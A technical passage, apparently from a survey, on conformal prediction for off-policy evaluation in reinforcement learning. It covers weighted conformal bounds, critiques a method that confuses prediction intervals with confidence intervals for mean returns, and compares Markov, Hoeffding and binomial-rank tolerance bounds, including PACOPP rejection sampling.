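| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 91% | 9.97 |
| Weighted conformal, exact weights | 90% | 9.59 |
| Ordinary conformal, no weights | 85% | 9.00 |
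| Quantiles simulated from the outcome model | 87% | 8.33 |
| Quantiles of the reweighted outcome distribution | 94% | 43.12 |

Ignoring the change of policy lowered coverage by five points, and using estimated weights instead of the true ones made the intervals about 4% wider. The last row uses the distribution estimate from *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. It produces the same interval for every starting situation, so the interval has to be wide enough to account for all the differences between situations. This is fine for someone who wants one bound for all episodes, but it is a serious defect for a doctor with a particular patient.

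Zhang and colleagues instead select a subsample of the records that resembles data from the target policy, and extend this method to several steps.

### Several decisions per episode

When an episode has many steps, the weight can depend only on the starting situation and the candidate cost. The importance ratio ρ is the obvious choice, but it can't be used because it depends on the next episode's actions, which haven't happened yet.

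Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the correct weight is the average ratio among episodes with that starting situation and that cost:

w(x, c) = E_β[ ρ | X = x, C = c ].

This is because each trajectory's probability under the target policy is ρ times its probability under the behaviour policy. Summing the target policy's probabilities over all trajectories that start from x and have cost c, then dividing by the behaviour policy's total probability for the same trajectories, gives the mean of ρ among them.

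This averaging removes any variation in ρ that is unrelated to cost. In the ten-step example, the actions don't influence the cost, so the average ratio is 1 at every cost, even though individual ratios are as high as 357. With exact weights, the 95% bound for policy B from 1,000 reweighted episodes would be the ordinary bound, about 27. But if every action can be determined from the cost, averaging leaves the ratios unchanged, so the weights vary just as much.

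The difficulty is that the analyst has to estimate the average. Foffano and colleagues consider three ways:

- Learn a model of the environment, simulate both policies and compare how often each produces the cost c. This takes a great many simulations, because hardly any simulated trajectory has exactly the required total. They found that it doesn't work for problems with several steps.
- Average the ratios of the training trajectories that share a starting state and a total. This requires a finite number of states and totals, and enough trajectories for each combination.
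- Fit a function of x and c to the ratios by least squares, since the function with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional mean. Over long horizons most ratios are near 0 and a few are enormous, so a neural network tends to learn to output 0 everywhere.

### What an error in the weights costs

Let ŵ be the estimated weight, scaled so that it averages 1 over the behaviour policy's episodes. Taufiq and colleagues prove for one decision, and Foffano and colleagues for several, that coverage is then at least 1 − α − Δ_w, where

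Δ_w = ½ E_β | ŵ(X, C) − w(X, C) |.

The estimated weights describe a slightly wrong target policy, and the bound is valid for that policy. Δ_w is the total variation distance between the distributions of starting situation and cost under that policy and the true target policy, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the opening example, suppose the analyst believes disasters are three times as common under A as in the records, when they are six times as common. The weights then describe a policy under which 1.5% of episodes are disasters instead of 3%, so Δ_w is 0.015 and a nominal 99% bound might cover only 97.5% of episodes. The analyst can't compute Δ_w from the data because it depends on the true weights.

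Estimating the weights brings back the noise that averaging removed, and the ten-step example shows how large the resulting error can get. Suppose the analyst doesn't know that every weight is 1 and estimates the weights by dividing 1,000 training episodes into ten groups by cost and averaging the ratios in each. Most groups contain no episode with all ten preferred actions, and their estimates tend to be too low. A group that contains one gets a weight of around 4. On average Δ_w is about 0.34, so the guarantee drops from 95% to about 61%. Actual coverage can be much closer to 95%, since Δ_w allows for the worst possible arrangement of the errors. But keeping the drop in the guarantee below 5 percentage points takes about 100,000 training episodes.

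Foffano and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a number of training trajectories that is enough to make every estimated weight accurate. This number grows with the square of the range of ρ. For estimating all ten weights here to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it is about 38 million trajectories in each group.

### Intervals that can move

The usual score in this work uses a lower and an upper quantile of the cost, learned for each starting situation from the behaviour policy's records. The score is how far a cost falls outside the range between them, and it is negative for costs inside. The conformal step then adds the same margin at both ends, so the interval stays centred on the behaviour policy's costs.

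Suppose the learned range is 30 to 50, and the target policy's costs lie between 10 and 20. With a single margin for both ends, the interval has to extend 20 units down to include 10, so it also extends 20 units up and runs from 10 to 70. Foffano and colleagues instead compute a separate margin for each end, at level 1 − α/2. The chance of missing on each side is then at most α/2, so the total chance is at most α. Margins can be negative, so a lower margin of 20 and an upper margin of −30 give an interval from 10 to 20. A second version of their method drops the learned range and takes weighted quantiles of the total costs directly.

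An analyst who is checking a cost limit can compute the upper margin alone and spend the whole of α on it.

### The inventory experiment

Foffano and colleagues tested three versions of their method, one with the symmetric score and two with separate margins, on a simulated shop with room for ten items. Each day the shop orders zero to ten items, pays for the order and for storage, and earns money by meeting random demand. They used two variants of the shop, with different demand rates and fixed order costs, and episodes of 20 or 40 days.

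Each policy either follows a near-optimal ordering rule or orders a random amount. The behaviour policy ordered randomly 40% of the time, and the target policies did so between 15% and 65% of the time. At either extreme, the mean of ρ² is about 56 over 20 days and about 3,200 over 40, so doubling the horizon makes the problem far harder. The target coverage was 90%, and the weights came from averaging ratios over matching training trajectories. The results were averaged over 30 runs, each with 2,000 test starting points.

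With 20-day episodes, the symmetric score kept 90% coverage for every target policy, but its intervals widened as the target policy diverged from the behaviour policy. The versions with separate margins had better coverage and shorter intervals, which shifted with the target policy. A comparison method, which has no coverage guarantee, estimated the target policy's quantiles by importance sampling and the bootstrap. Its intervals matched the new ones when the two policies were similar, but became too short and off-centre as the policies diverged, and coverage fell quickly. With 40-day episodes, this method kept 90% coverage only when the target policy was almost the same as the behaviour policy.

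All the conformal versions had better coverage than this comparison method. But it was a weak baseline, because it used only the calibration trajectories that began in the same state and put no weight at infinity. Foffano and colleagues concede that adding a conformal step to it would have made the comparison fairer. Their theorem covers the total reward of one trajectory, although they describe their intervals as being for the policy's value.

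### Episodes without an end

Some processes, such as treatment for a chronic illness, have no natural last step. Their total cost is usually a discounted sum, in which the cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. No finite record contains the whole sum, so there are no total costs to rank, and a ratio over the whole trajectory would be too variable to be useful.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, observe the first k steps and fill in the rest from a model. They work with rewards. In terms of costs, their method is:

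1. From part of the records, learn an approximate distribution of the remaining discounted cost from each state under the target policy.
2. For each state in the calibration records, add up the next k discounted costs. Then draw a remaining cost from the learned distribution at the state reached after k steps, multiply it by γᵏ and add it. The result is a pseudo-return, which stands in for the full sum.
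3. Score each calibration state by the distance between its pseudo-return and the model's mean prediction.
4. Draw a random subsample of these states, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and compute an ordinary conformal interval from it.
5. Repeat step 4 many times and keep the values that enough of the intervals contain.

The weight in step 4 contains only k action ratios, plus a correction for calibration states from the middle of a trajectory instead of the beginning. With k = 2 in the ten-step example, the mean squared action ratio would be 2.7 instead of 141.

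Step 5 keeps the result from depending on a single subsample. For a 90% interval, for example, each subsample can produce a 95% interval, and the final set contains the values that lie in at least half of those intervals. The final set misses the true cost only when more than half of the intervals miss it, which happens at most 10% of the time if each interval misses it 5% of the time.

Two approximations weaken the guarantee. As the number of calibration records goes to infinity, Gan and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

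1 − α − ½ E|ŵ − w| − √( 2 L γᵏ W ).

The third term is the loss from weight errors, averaged over the possible starting times. In the last term, L is the highest probability density of the discounted cost. W is the learned distribution's error in the worst state, measured as the average distance costs must be shifted to turn it into the true distribution. A larger k shrinks the last term because the model's contribution is discounted more, but it makes the weights harder to estimate. The theorem gives no guarantee for finite datasets.

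The last term is far too pessimistic to use as a correction. For a cost spread evenly over 20 units, L is 0.05. If the model is off by 1 unit and γ is 0.8, the term lowers the guaranteed coverage by 28 percentage points at k = 1 and still by 18 at k = 5. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy like A, because a cost of exactly 500 has positive probability and so the density has no upper limit.

In simulations, coverage was much better than that. The table gives results for a process with two states, γ = 0.8 and 400 recorded trajectories of 30 steps, averaged over 100 repetitions. The target coverage was 90%.

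| Observed steps, k | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

Gan and colleagues recommend two or three steps. Without the conformal step, intervals built from the learned distribution's quantiles had too little coverage in this process and in one with continuous states. On mountain car, the hill-climbing simulation, coverage was again close to 90%, even though total rewards there are discrete and the theorem's density condition fails.

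They also compared their method with that of Foffano and colleagues on the two-state process, with the horizon fixed at 20 steps, and found that their own method gave better coverage and shorter intervals. For the older method, they estimated the weights by linear regression on the ratios. This is a variant of the least-squares approach that Foffano and colleagues had described as difficult to train and had left out of their own experiments. The two policies were also similar, with a mean ρ² over the 20 steps below 3, compared with 56 at the extremes of the inventory experiment. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better when the policies differ a lot.

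## Where does off-policy work run the two together, and why?

The conformal methods for bounding one episode's cost grew out of off-policy evaluation, which usually estimates a policy's mean return. Some papers in this area present a range for one episode's return as a range for the mean return. In the paper by Foffano and colleagues, this confusion is mostly a matter of wording, but *PERRY* relies on it in the claim it makes for one of its two proposed intervals.

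### A stated target that the theorem doesn't cover

Foffano and colleagues define a policy's value function as the expected total reward from a given starting state, and they say they aim to predict it. They take X to be the starting state and the output Y to be the value function at X. They also describe conformal prediction as a technique for deriving confidence intervals.

When they derive the weights, however, Y is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory, which they call the trajectory's "value". Their Proposition 1 bounds the probability that the interval contains this random sum.

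The proposition can't be about the value function, because the records contain total rewards but no observed values of the mean to calibrate on. The weights wouldn't make sense either, because they compare how likely the same Y is under the two policies. If Y were the mean, each policy would have exactly one possible Y for each starting state, and the two would usually differ.

The proposition is correct if read as a statement about the next return. The experiment fits that reading, because Foffano and colleagues evaluate a "prediction interval for the cumulative return". But in their abstract they describe an interval that contains "the true reward of the target policy", which most readers would take to mean the expected reward.

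### How CP-Gen builds its interval

CP-Gen, the method in *PERRY* for a single starting state, is meant to give a confidence interval for V(s), the mean return from state s. The suggested use is a clinician who treats all patients at the same stage of a disease with the same policy. The method starts from the identity

V(s) = Ṽ(s) + [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ],

where Ṽ(s) is the mean return from s in a generative model trained on the records. The analyst can find Ṽ(s) by running enough simulations. The term in brackets is the model's bias at s, and the analyst has to estimate it from real data.

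For a 95% interval, the steps are:

1. Split the recorded trajectories into two halves and train the generative model on the first.
2. For each trajectory τ in the second half, simulate several trajectories τ̃ from the same starting state under the behaviour policy. Compute the difference in return, J(τ) − J(τ̃), for each pair.
3. Weight each difference by how much more or less likely it is under the target policy, using pairs from the first half to estimate the weights.
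4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% weighted quantiles of the differences as the ends of a band Ĉ(s).
5. Simulate the target policy from s to obtain Ṽ(s), and add it to both ends of the band.

The weight in step 3 corrects both trajectories in a pair, so it averages products of two importance ratios. In the ten-step example, using products raises the mean squared ratio from 141 to about 19,800.

The exact weight is an average over pairs that match in starting state and difference in return. Exact matches don't occur when states are continuous, so CP-Gen averages over pairs that are close in both. Widening the neighbourhood brings in more pairs but mixes those that should have different weights. *PERRY* bounds the loss of coverage from this approximation, assuming that the policies, the environment and the weights all vary smoothly.

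With the best neighbourhood size, that bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(3d+5)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of measurements that describe a state. If d is 1, halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. If d is 8, as in the sepsis simulator, it takes more than 500 million times as much. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

The proof also treats the pairs as independent, but step 2 uses each recorded trajectory in several pairs, so a single trajectory with an unusual return affects many of the differences.

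### Where the argument breaks

*PERRY* first approximates the model's bias by the average of many pair differences, which is reasonable because V(s) − Ṽ(s) is the mean difference under the target policy. It then replaces that average with a band that should contain the difference for one new pair, and calls the shifted band a valid confidence interval for V(s).

Theorem 1 in *PERRY* states that

P( J(τ) − J(τ̃) ∈ Ĉ(S) ) ≥ 1 − α − Δ_w,

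where Δ_w is the loss from errors in the weights. The theorem covers the difference for one pair but doesn't mention the mean difference. It also averages over random starting states S, whereas the clinician has a particular state s.

The appendix doesn't connect a single episode's return to the policy's expected return. Its proof of Theorem 1 bounds Δ_w and then cites Foffano and colleagues' proposition on estimated weights, which is also about a single random outcome. *PERRY* assumes that returns have an upper limit, which could help connect the two quantities, but the interval's endpoints don't depend on that limit.

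The closest thing to a justification is a remark in the main text that conformal prediction doesn't guarantee coverage for individual cases, but that marginal coverage is enough here because V(s) is itself an expectation.

Marginal coverage measures only how often the difference falls inside the band, so a difference just outside the band counts the same as one a thousand times larger. But the mean difference depends on the size of every difference.

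Suppose policy A is both the behaviour policy and the target policy, so every weight is 1, and the starting state doesn't affect costs. Suppose also that the generative model omits the disasters and always predicts a cost of 10, the mean of A's ordinary episodes. A 90% band leaves out the top 5% of differences, which include all the disasters. Adding the predicted 10 gives an interval from about 1 to 19.6. This interval contains the next cost about 90% of the time, but with 1,000 calibration episodes it contains A's mean cost of 24.7 in fewer than one dataset in a thousand.

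If the model instead reproduces the full spread of ordinary costs from 0 to 20, the pair differences vary more, and the interval widens to about −3.6 to 25.9. This includes 24.7 only by luck, because if the disasters cost 600 instead of 500, the interval would stay the same but A's mean would be 27.7, which is outside it.

*PERRY* assumes that the differences have a probability density that stays between two positive limits. A violates this assumption because its disasters all cost exactly 500, but the argument would still fail if A satisfied it. Spreading the disasters between 490 and 510, and putting a tiny probability on the costs between 20 and 490, would satisfy the assumption and barely change the numbers.

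The interval fails differently when the model simulates disasters that never happen. Suppose every real episode costs 10, but simulated episodes cost 10 in 99% of cases and 1,010 in the other 1%. The simulated mean is then 20. Since the pair difference is 0 in 99% of cases, a 95% band computed from plenty of data contains only 0, and the shifted interval contains only 20. The interval therefore misses both the mean cost and the next episode's cost, which are both 10, even though Theorem 1 holds.

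This second failure occurs because CP-Gen measures differences from individual simulated returns but shifts the band by the simulated mean. The analyst could avoid it by subtracting the simulated mean for the starting state from each recorded return. With correct weights, the shifted band would then be a valid prediction interval for the next return, but still not a confidence interval for V(s). DR-PPI averages its differences and gives an interval for a mean.

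### What the coverage experiments show

*PERRY* reports how often CP-Gen's nominal 95% intervals contained V(s) in repeated runs. The table also gives an example interval for each setting. All figures are for rewards.

| Setting | V(s) | Example interval | Runs that contained V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −413 | −4,449 to 1,082 | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.40 | −1.36 to 0.54 | 46 of 50 (92%) |
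| HalfCheetah | 1,990 | 1,964 to 2,004 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| MIMIC-IV | 1 | 0.977 to 1.101 | 47 of 50 (94%) |

*PERRY* attributes the rates below 95% to errors in the weights, caused for example by the sepsis simulator's discrete states and two very different policies. Chance alone could also explain these rates, because a method with exactly 95% coverage would succeed in 46 or fewer of 50 runs about a quarter of the time.

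What these rates mean depends on how the experimenters obtained the true V(s). In the MIMIC-IV hospital records, the behaviour group received lower doses of potassium and the target group received higher doses, and the true value is the average return in the target group. But 20 measurements describe each patient's state, so very few patients can share a starting state. If the V(s) for a state comes from a single patient, the test measured coverage of that patient's outcome rather than of a mean. *PERRY* doesn't explain how V(s) was calculated for the three simulators.

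Even if all four true values are accurate, good results don't validate the inference. A range that contains most individual differences usually contains their mean too, unless rare, very large differences contribute a lot to the mean. In the inventory example, the interval is about 5,500 wide and V(s) is almost 1,500 from the nearer end, so the interval could contain V(s) even if the reasoning behind it were unsound.

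HalfCheetah is also an easy case because the environment is deterministic, according to *PERRY*. If the policy were deterministic too, every episode from s would have the same return, and a prediction interval for the return would also be an interval for its mean. The experiments vary the number and quality of the simulated trajectories, but not how skewed the pair differences are, which would expose the problem.

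A coverage rate close to 95% isn't evidence for the argument either. With plenty of data and accurate weights, the band would usually contain the mean difference in nearly all datasets or in almost none, as happened with the prediction bounds for A and B and their means. Intermediate rates arise when the band varies a lot between datasets. Such variation is plausible here, since one set of tests used only 60 recorded trajectories for inventory control and 200 for sepsis.

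Like DR-PPI's, CP-Gen's coverage fell in the inventory simulation when the assumed behaviour policy was wrong. It dropped from 98% to 84% with errors of 0.01 in the action probabilities, and to 80% with errors of 0.03. *PERRY* describes the methods as robust to small errors of this kind.

### Shared words and mixed comparisons

The word "value" accounts for some of the confusion. In reinforcement learning it normally means an expected return, but Foffano and colleagues also use it for the total reward of one trajectory. They refer to quantiles of the behaviour policy's value from a given starting state, where "value" must mean the return of one trajectory because an expected return is a single fixed number. "Reward" is just as ambiguous, because a policy's reward can be what it receives in one run or what it receives on average.

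*PERRY* keeps "return" and "value" apart but still runs the two kinds of interval together, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. It lists the conformal intervals of Taufiq and colleagues and of Foffano and colleagues as earlier work on confidence intervals, alongside the limits for the mean by Thomas and colleagues. It also calls its own result for V(s) both a "conformal prediction interval" and a "confidence interval". The two guarantees also look alike, and researchers call the probability in both "coverage".

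Conformal prediction probably contributes too, because it needs records that pair each input with an observed output. In off-policy evaluation the input is the starting state, and the desired output is V(s), which nobody observes. The return is the obvious substitute. The calculation then runs without any error, but the resulting guarantee is for returns rather than V(s).

Comparing intervals that have different targets hides the difference further. One table in *PERRY* compares CP-Gen with the method of Foffano and colleagues and with a bootstrap interval based on a Q-function, a learned estimate of the expected return from each state and action. The method of Foffano and colleagues is designed to cover a single return, while the bootstrap is designed to cover the mean. *PERRY* scores all three by whether they contain V(s) and, if so, by how short they are. A prediction interval can miss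 V(s) and still meet its own guarantee, and it will usually be longer than a good confidence interval.

On HalfCheetah, for example, the interval from the method of Foffano and colleagues runs from 1,750 to 1,940. *PERRY* marks it as containing the mean, V(s), but V(s) is 1,990. This miss wouldn't show that the method had failed, because its interval isn't guaranteed to cover the mean. The table has the same error for the bootstrap on MIMIC-IV, where the interval runs from −1.28 to 0.92 and the stated V(s) is 1. That miss would count against the bootstrap, because its interval is meant to cover the mean.

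Coverage rates are also hard to compare. *PERRY* plots the rates of CP-Gen and DR-PPI together, although CP-Gen's intervals are for the mean return from a particular starting state and DR-PPI's are for the mean over all starting states. In HalfCheetah, CP-Gen's intervals average 65 units in width and DR-PPI's average 292, but the narrower intervals don't make CP-Gen a more precise way to estimate the policy's overall mean, because CP-Gen doesn't estimate that mean.

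Other papers avoid the confusion by defining the target more carefully. Zhang and colleagues give the next outcome under the target policy its own symbol, which clearly distinguishes a confidence interval for its expectation from a prediction interval for the outcome. Their wording is not fully consistent, because they call the value under a given starting condition the "individual effect" but then construct intervals for the outcome itself.

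For problems with a single decision, Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, also distinguish marginal coverage from coverage for the analyst's own dataset and from coverage for a particular starting situation. Their prediction interval has the same kind of guarantee as a tolerance bound. *PERRY*, by contrast, says marginal coverage is sufficient and considers only the objection that it doesn't guarantee coverage for individual cases. It doesn't mention that coverage of a pair difference isn't coverage of its mean.

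### The same confusion among experts in other fields

Researchers outside reinforcement learning also struggle to distinguish the precision of an average from the spread of individual outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomised experiments on this with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty.

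Participants looked at charts of the same scientific findings in one of three forms. One showed only inferential uncertainty, meaning how precisely a study had estimated its result. Another showed only how much individual outcomes varied, and the third showed both. Participants then answered questions about the size and importance of the findings. Charts with only inferential uncertainty could lead even these experts to overestimate treatment effects significantly. Showing both made their perceptions more accurate and, on average, didn't appear to change their other subjective impressions of the results.

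Policy B shows how such an overestimate can arise. Suppose a new treatment lowers every cost under B by 1, so that the mean falls from 18 to 17. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence intervals for the means are about 17 ± 0.36 and 18 ± 0.36. These intervals don't overlap, so on a chart the new treatment looks reliably better. But individual costs in each group still spread over 20 units, so a randomly chosen patient on the new treatment has a lower cost than one on the old treatment only about 55% of the time.

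The experiments by Zhang, Heck and colleagues make it less surprising that technically skilled authors and reviewers could overlook the problem in CP-Gen, but the participants made the opposite mistake. They saw a narrow range for an average and overestimated the effect, as if individual outcomes varied equally little. The argument for CP-Gen goes from a range for individual differences to a claim about their average. The experiments are therefore evidence that experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, but they don't measure how often experts mistake a prediction interval for a confidence interval.

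## How does a conformal bound become a bound on a cost quantile?

A conformal bound on the next cost is close to a confidence limit for a quantile of the cost, though it can be a very poor confidence limit for the mean. When the records come from the policy under test, the analyst only has to use a slightly higher-ranked cost to get a confidence limit for the quantile. When they come from another policy, the analyst needs many more records, because most of them have to be thrown away.

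### A tolerance bound is a confidence limit for a quantile

Let U(D) be an upper bound that an analyst computes from a dataset D and applies to every future episode, whatever its starting state. Let q be the cost quantile at level 1 − ε. U(D) is a tolerance bound if, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of future episodes cost more than it. It is an upper confidence limit for the quantile if

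P( q ≤ U(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

These two requirements are equivalent, for the same reason that chance and quantile constraints are. For any number u, the share of episodes that cost more than u is at most ε if and only if q ≤ u. Taking u = U(D) shows that the two events occur for the same datasets, so they have the same probability.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution, so it covers policy A with its jump at 500. It also doesn't depend on how the analyst computed U(D) or which policy produced the data.

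### How often the plain conformal bound falls short

The coverage of a conformal bound varies from one calibration set to another, but its distribution is known exactly if costs have no ties. A bound's coverage is the share of the policy's episodes that cost no more than the bound. Without ties, the shares calculated this way for the n recorded costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the cost distribution. The coverage of the k-th smallest cost is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with ties, this Beta distribution is a lower bound on the coverage.

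For 1,000 episodes and a 95% target, the bound is the 951st smallest cost, and its coverage has a Beta(951, 50) distribution. Coverage is below 95% when at least 951 of the 1,000 uniform numbers are below 0.95, which happens in about 48% of datasets. The "95%" bound is therefore an upper limit for the 95th percentile with only 52% confidence.

The shortfall is usually small. Under policy B, whose 95th percentile is 27, the standard deviation of the bound is about 0.14. But the bound is too low in nearly half of all datasets, so it can't serve as a 95% confidence bound.

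*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows this variation on real data. Vovk built prediction sets for whether a message was spam, using 999 calibration messages and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate on 1,000 test messages ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of this range comes from the limited size of the test sets.

### The conversion by Markov's inequality

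One way to gain confidence is to ask for a much smaller marginal error rate. Let M(D) be the share of future episodes that cost more than U(D). Marginal coverage at level 1 − α means that M(D) averages at most α over datasets. Since M(D) can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives

P( M(D) > ε ) ≤ E[M(D)] / ε ≤ α / ε.

If α = εδ, the right-hand side is δ, so the conformal bound is a tolerance bound. If M(D) exceeded ε in more than a fraction δ of datasets, those datasets alone would raise its average above α = εδ.

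For ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the analyst needs α = 0.005, which is a 99.5% prediction bound. The bound is finite only if there are at least 199 episodes. For ε = δ = 0.05, the analyst needs a 99.75% bound, which is finite only with at least 399 episodes.

This bound is extremely cautious when the episodes come from the policy itself. With 199 episodes, the bound is the largest recorded cost. If the policy's costs have no ties, more than 10% of future episodes exceed the bound only if all 199 recorded costs are below the 90th percentile. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁹⁹, or less than one in a billion, whereas the analyst was willing to accept one in twenty.

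The advantage of Markov's inequality is that it needs nothing except marginal coverage. It therefore also works for weighted conformal prediction, where the recorded episodes come from another policy and the Beta distribution no longer applies. But the small α causes two problems there:

- At the 99.75% level with 1,000 episodes, the weighted quantile becomes infinite for a candidate cost only 2.5 times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, compared with 53 times at the 95% level.
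- Errors in estimated weights add to α. The sum has to stay within εδ, so at ε = δ = 0.05 a loss of coverage of just a quarter of a percentage point uses up the whole allowance.

### The same argument for one starting state

Markov's inequality also gives the median result of Medarametla and Candès. For a given dataset and starting state, let M now be the probability that the next cost falls outside a 97.5% prediction interval. M averages at most 0.025, and it is at least 0.5 whenever the interval misses the median. The interval therefore misses the median with probability at most 0.025/0.5, or 5%.

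Their version for other quantiles is the εδ rule. If the next cost exceeds an upper bound with probability at most εδ, the bound is at or above the (1 − ε)-quantile of cost given the new episode's starting state with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability is over both datasets and starting states, so the bound could be too low for a few rare starting states, whatever the dataset.

Medarametla and Candès prove that this rule can't be relaxed for the standard conformal method. An example adapted to costs shows why. Suppose the starting state is a number x, uniform between 0 and 1. An episode costs x with probability slightly above one half and otherwise costs nothing, so the median cost from state x is x. An analyst who ranks raw costs gets a 95% prediction bound of about 0.9 in every state, because only about half of the episodes that start above 0.9 exceed it. The bound is therefore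 below the median in about 10% of states, the most that Markov's inequality allows.

In that example, all the misses are concentrated in a tenth of the states. For a single quantile of all the policy's costs, only the dataset varies, and the Beta distribution rules out such concentration, so ranks can give a much better bound.

### The conversion by ranks

Take the cost at rank r as the bound. It is below the quantile q only if at least r of the n recorded costs are below q, so that at most n − r are at or above it. Each cost is at or above q with probability at least ε. The probability of failure is therefore at most

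P( Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − r ),

where Bin(n, ε) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. The analyst chooses the smallest rank r for which this is at most δ.

For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the probability of 38 or fewer successes is about 4.4%, and the probability of 39 or fewer is about 6.0%, so r = 1,000 − 38 = 962. This bound is only eleven ranks above the plain conformal bound, but it raises the confidence from 52% to 95.6%.

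The largest of n recorded costs is a valid bound once (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. This requires 29 episodes for ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and 59 for ε = δ = 0.05. Vovk traces these tolerance limits to Samuel Wilks's work in 1941, and the handbook table *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* lists the sample sizes. Vovk showed that the binomial condition holds for conformal prediction with any score, such as the error of a trained model. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) used the same binomial threshold to build prediction sets for neural networks.

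Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. The analyst runs ordinary conformal prediction at the error rate ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The table compares this method with the others. The last three columns are for 1,000 episodes and ε = δ = 0.05, and the costs are typical values.

| Method | Episodes needed, ε = 0.10, δ = 0.05 | Episodes needed, ε = δ = 0.05 | Rank | Bound for A | Bound for B |
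|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 199 | 399 | 999 | 500 | 28.0 |
| Hoeffding | 170 | 639 | 990 | 500 | 27.8 |
| Binomial ranks | 29 | 59 | 962 | 19.8 | 27.2 |

The choice has little effect on B's bound but a large effect on A's. About 30 of A's 1,000 episodes are disasters, so any rank above about 970 usually gives a bound of 500. At rank 962, the bound is usually below 20.

Unlike Markov's inequality, the binomial calculation requires independent episodes from the target policy.

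### PACOPP: turning one policy's records into another's

PACOPP, the method of Wan and colleagues, obtains independent episodes from the target policy by discarding some of the behaviour policy's records. It covers problems with one decision per episode. In terms of costs, the steps are:

1. For each recorded action, divide its probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. Let B be the largest value that this ratio can take anywhere.
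2. Keep each record with probability equal to its ratio divided by B.
3. Split the kept records into a training set and a calibration set of M records. On the training set, learn a lower and an upper cost quantile for each starting situation, at levels 1 − ε apart.
4. Score each calibration record by how far its cost falls outside the learned range. The score is negative for a cost inside the range.
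5. Find the largest k for which P(Bin(M, ε) ≤ k) is at most δ, and take the score at rank M − k. Extend the range by this score at both ends. If there is no such k, the interval is infinite.

Suppose the target policy gives each patient a high dose with probability 0.9, while the behaviour policy did so with probability 0.5. The ratios are 1.8 for a high dose and 0.2 for a low dose, so B is 1.8. The analyst keeps every high-dose record and one in nine of the low-dose records. Out of 1,000 records, about 556 remain, and 90% of them have a high dose.

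This works because a record's probability under the behaviour policy times its chance of being kept equals its probability under the target policy divided by B. B is the same for every record, so the kept records are distributed like the target policy's episodes. Since the ratios average 1, each record has an overall chance of 1/B of being kept, and the number kept follows a Bin(n, 1/B) distribution. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) had earlier combined the same kind of sampling with a binomial bound for cases where only the input distribution changes.

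Wan and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the interval misses at most a share ε of the target policy's outcomes, for any number of records. The rank argument applies for any given number of kept records, and averaging over that number preserves the guarantee. Unlike the method of Taufiq and colleagues, this one does not require a model of outcomes, because its steps use only the ratios of recorded actions.

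They also prove that, for scores without ties, the confidence is at most the requested 1 − δ plus a constant divided by √n. The constant is large, so with ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1, B = 2 and an even split, this limit is below 100% only with more than 300,000 records.

### What the simulations found

Wan and colleagues tested PACOPP on simulated data with a continuous action, such as a dose. The target policy's actions had the same mean as the behaviour policy's and half the standard deviation. They ran 1,000 simulations with 2,000 records each and aimed for 80% coverage. They treated the behaviour policy as unknown and estimated it with a neural network.

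The weighted conformal method of Taufiq and colleagues generally fell short of 80% coverage because it relied on an outcome model of the wrong form. PACOPP reached 80% in most cases, as did a simpler method that used the same rejection sampling but the ordinary conformal rank. Unlike the simpler method, PACOPP controls how often a dataset yields less than 80% coverage. Its intervals widened only moderately when Wan and colleagues reduced δ from 0.5 to 0.01.

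The binomial threshold explains the moderate growth. With 1,000 calibration records and a largest ratio of 2, about 500 remain after rejection. At δ = 0.01, the rank rises from 401 to about 421, so average coverage rises from 80% to about 84%. The test was also easy, since rejection removed only half of the records. The competing method might have done better with a correct outcome model.

When the behaviour policy is unknown, the limit on the share of misses rises from ε to ε plus the average absolute error of the estimated ratios. Wan and colleagues bound this error when the analyst picks the most likely policy from a finite list that includes the true one. With ten policies on the list, ratios of at most 2 and 1,000 training records, the extra share of misses is at most 41 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 100,000 training records, it is at most about 4 points.

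*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) finds a related limit. If the analyst knows nothing about how the input distribution has changed, any set with an exact finite-sample guarantee of this type must include almost every possible outcome with substantial probability. The paper's own method therefore has only an approximate guarantee, which holds in large samples.

### Rejection sampling for whole episodes

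Wan and colleagues leave problems that involve several decisions to future work, but the rejection step also works for whole episodes. The analyst replaces the single-action ratio with the episode's importance ratio ρ and keeps each episode with probability ρ/B. The proof is the same, with episodes in place of records.

This avoids the main difficulty of weighted conformal prediction over many steps, which is estimating the average ratio among episodes with the same cost. The analyst can compute each recorded episode's ratio if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known. The kept episodes are independent runs of the target policy, so the analyst can rank their costs directly.

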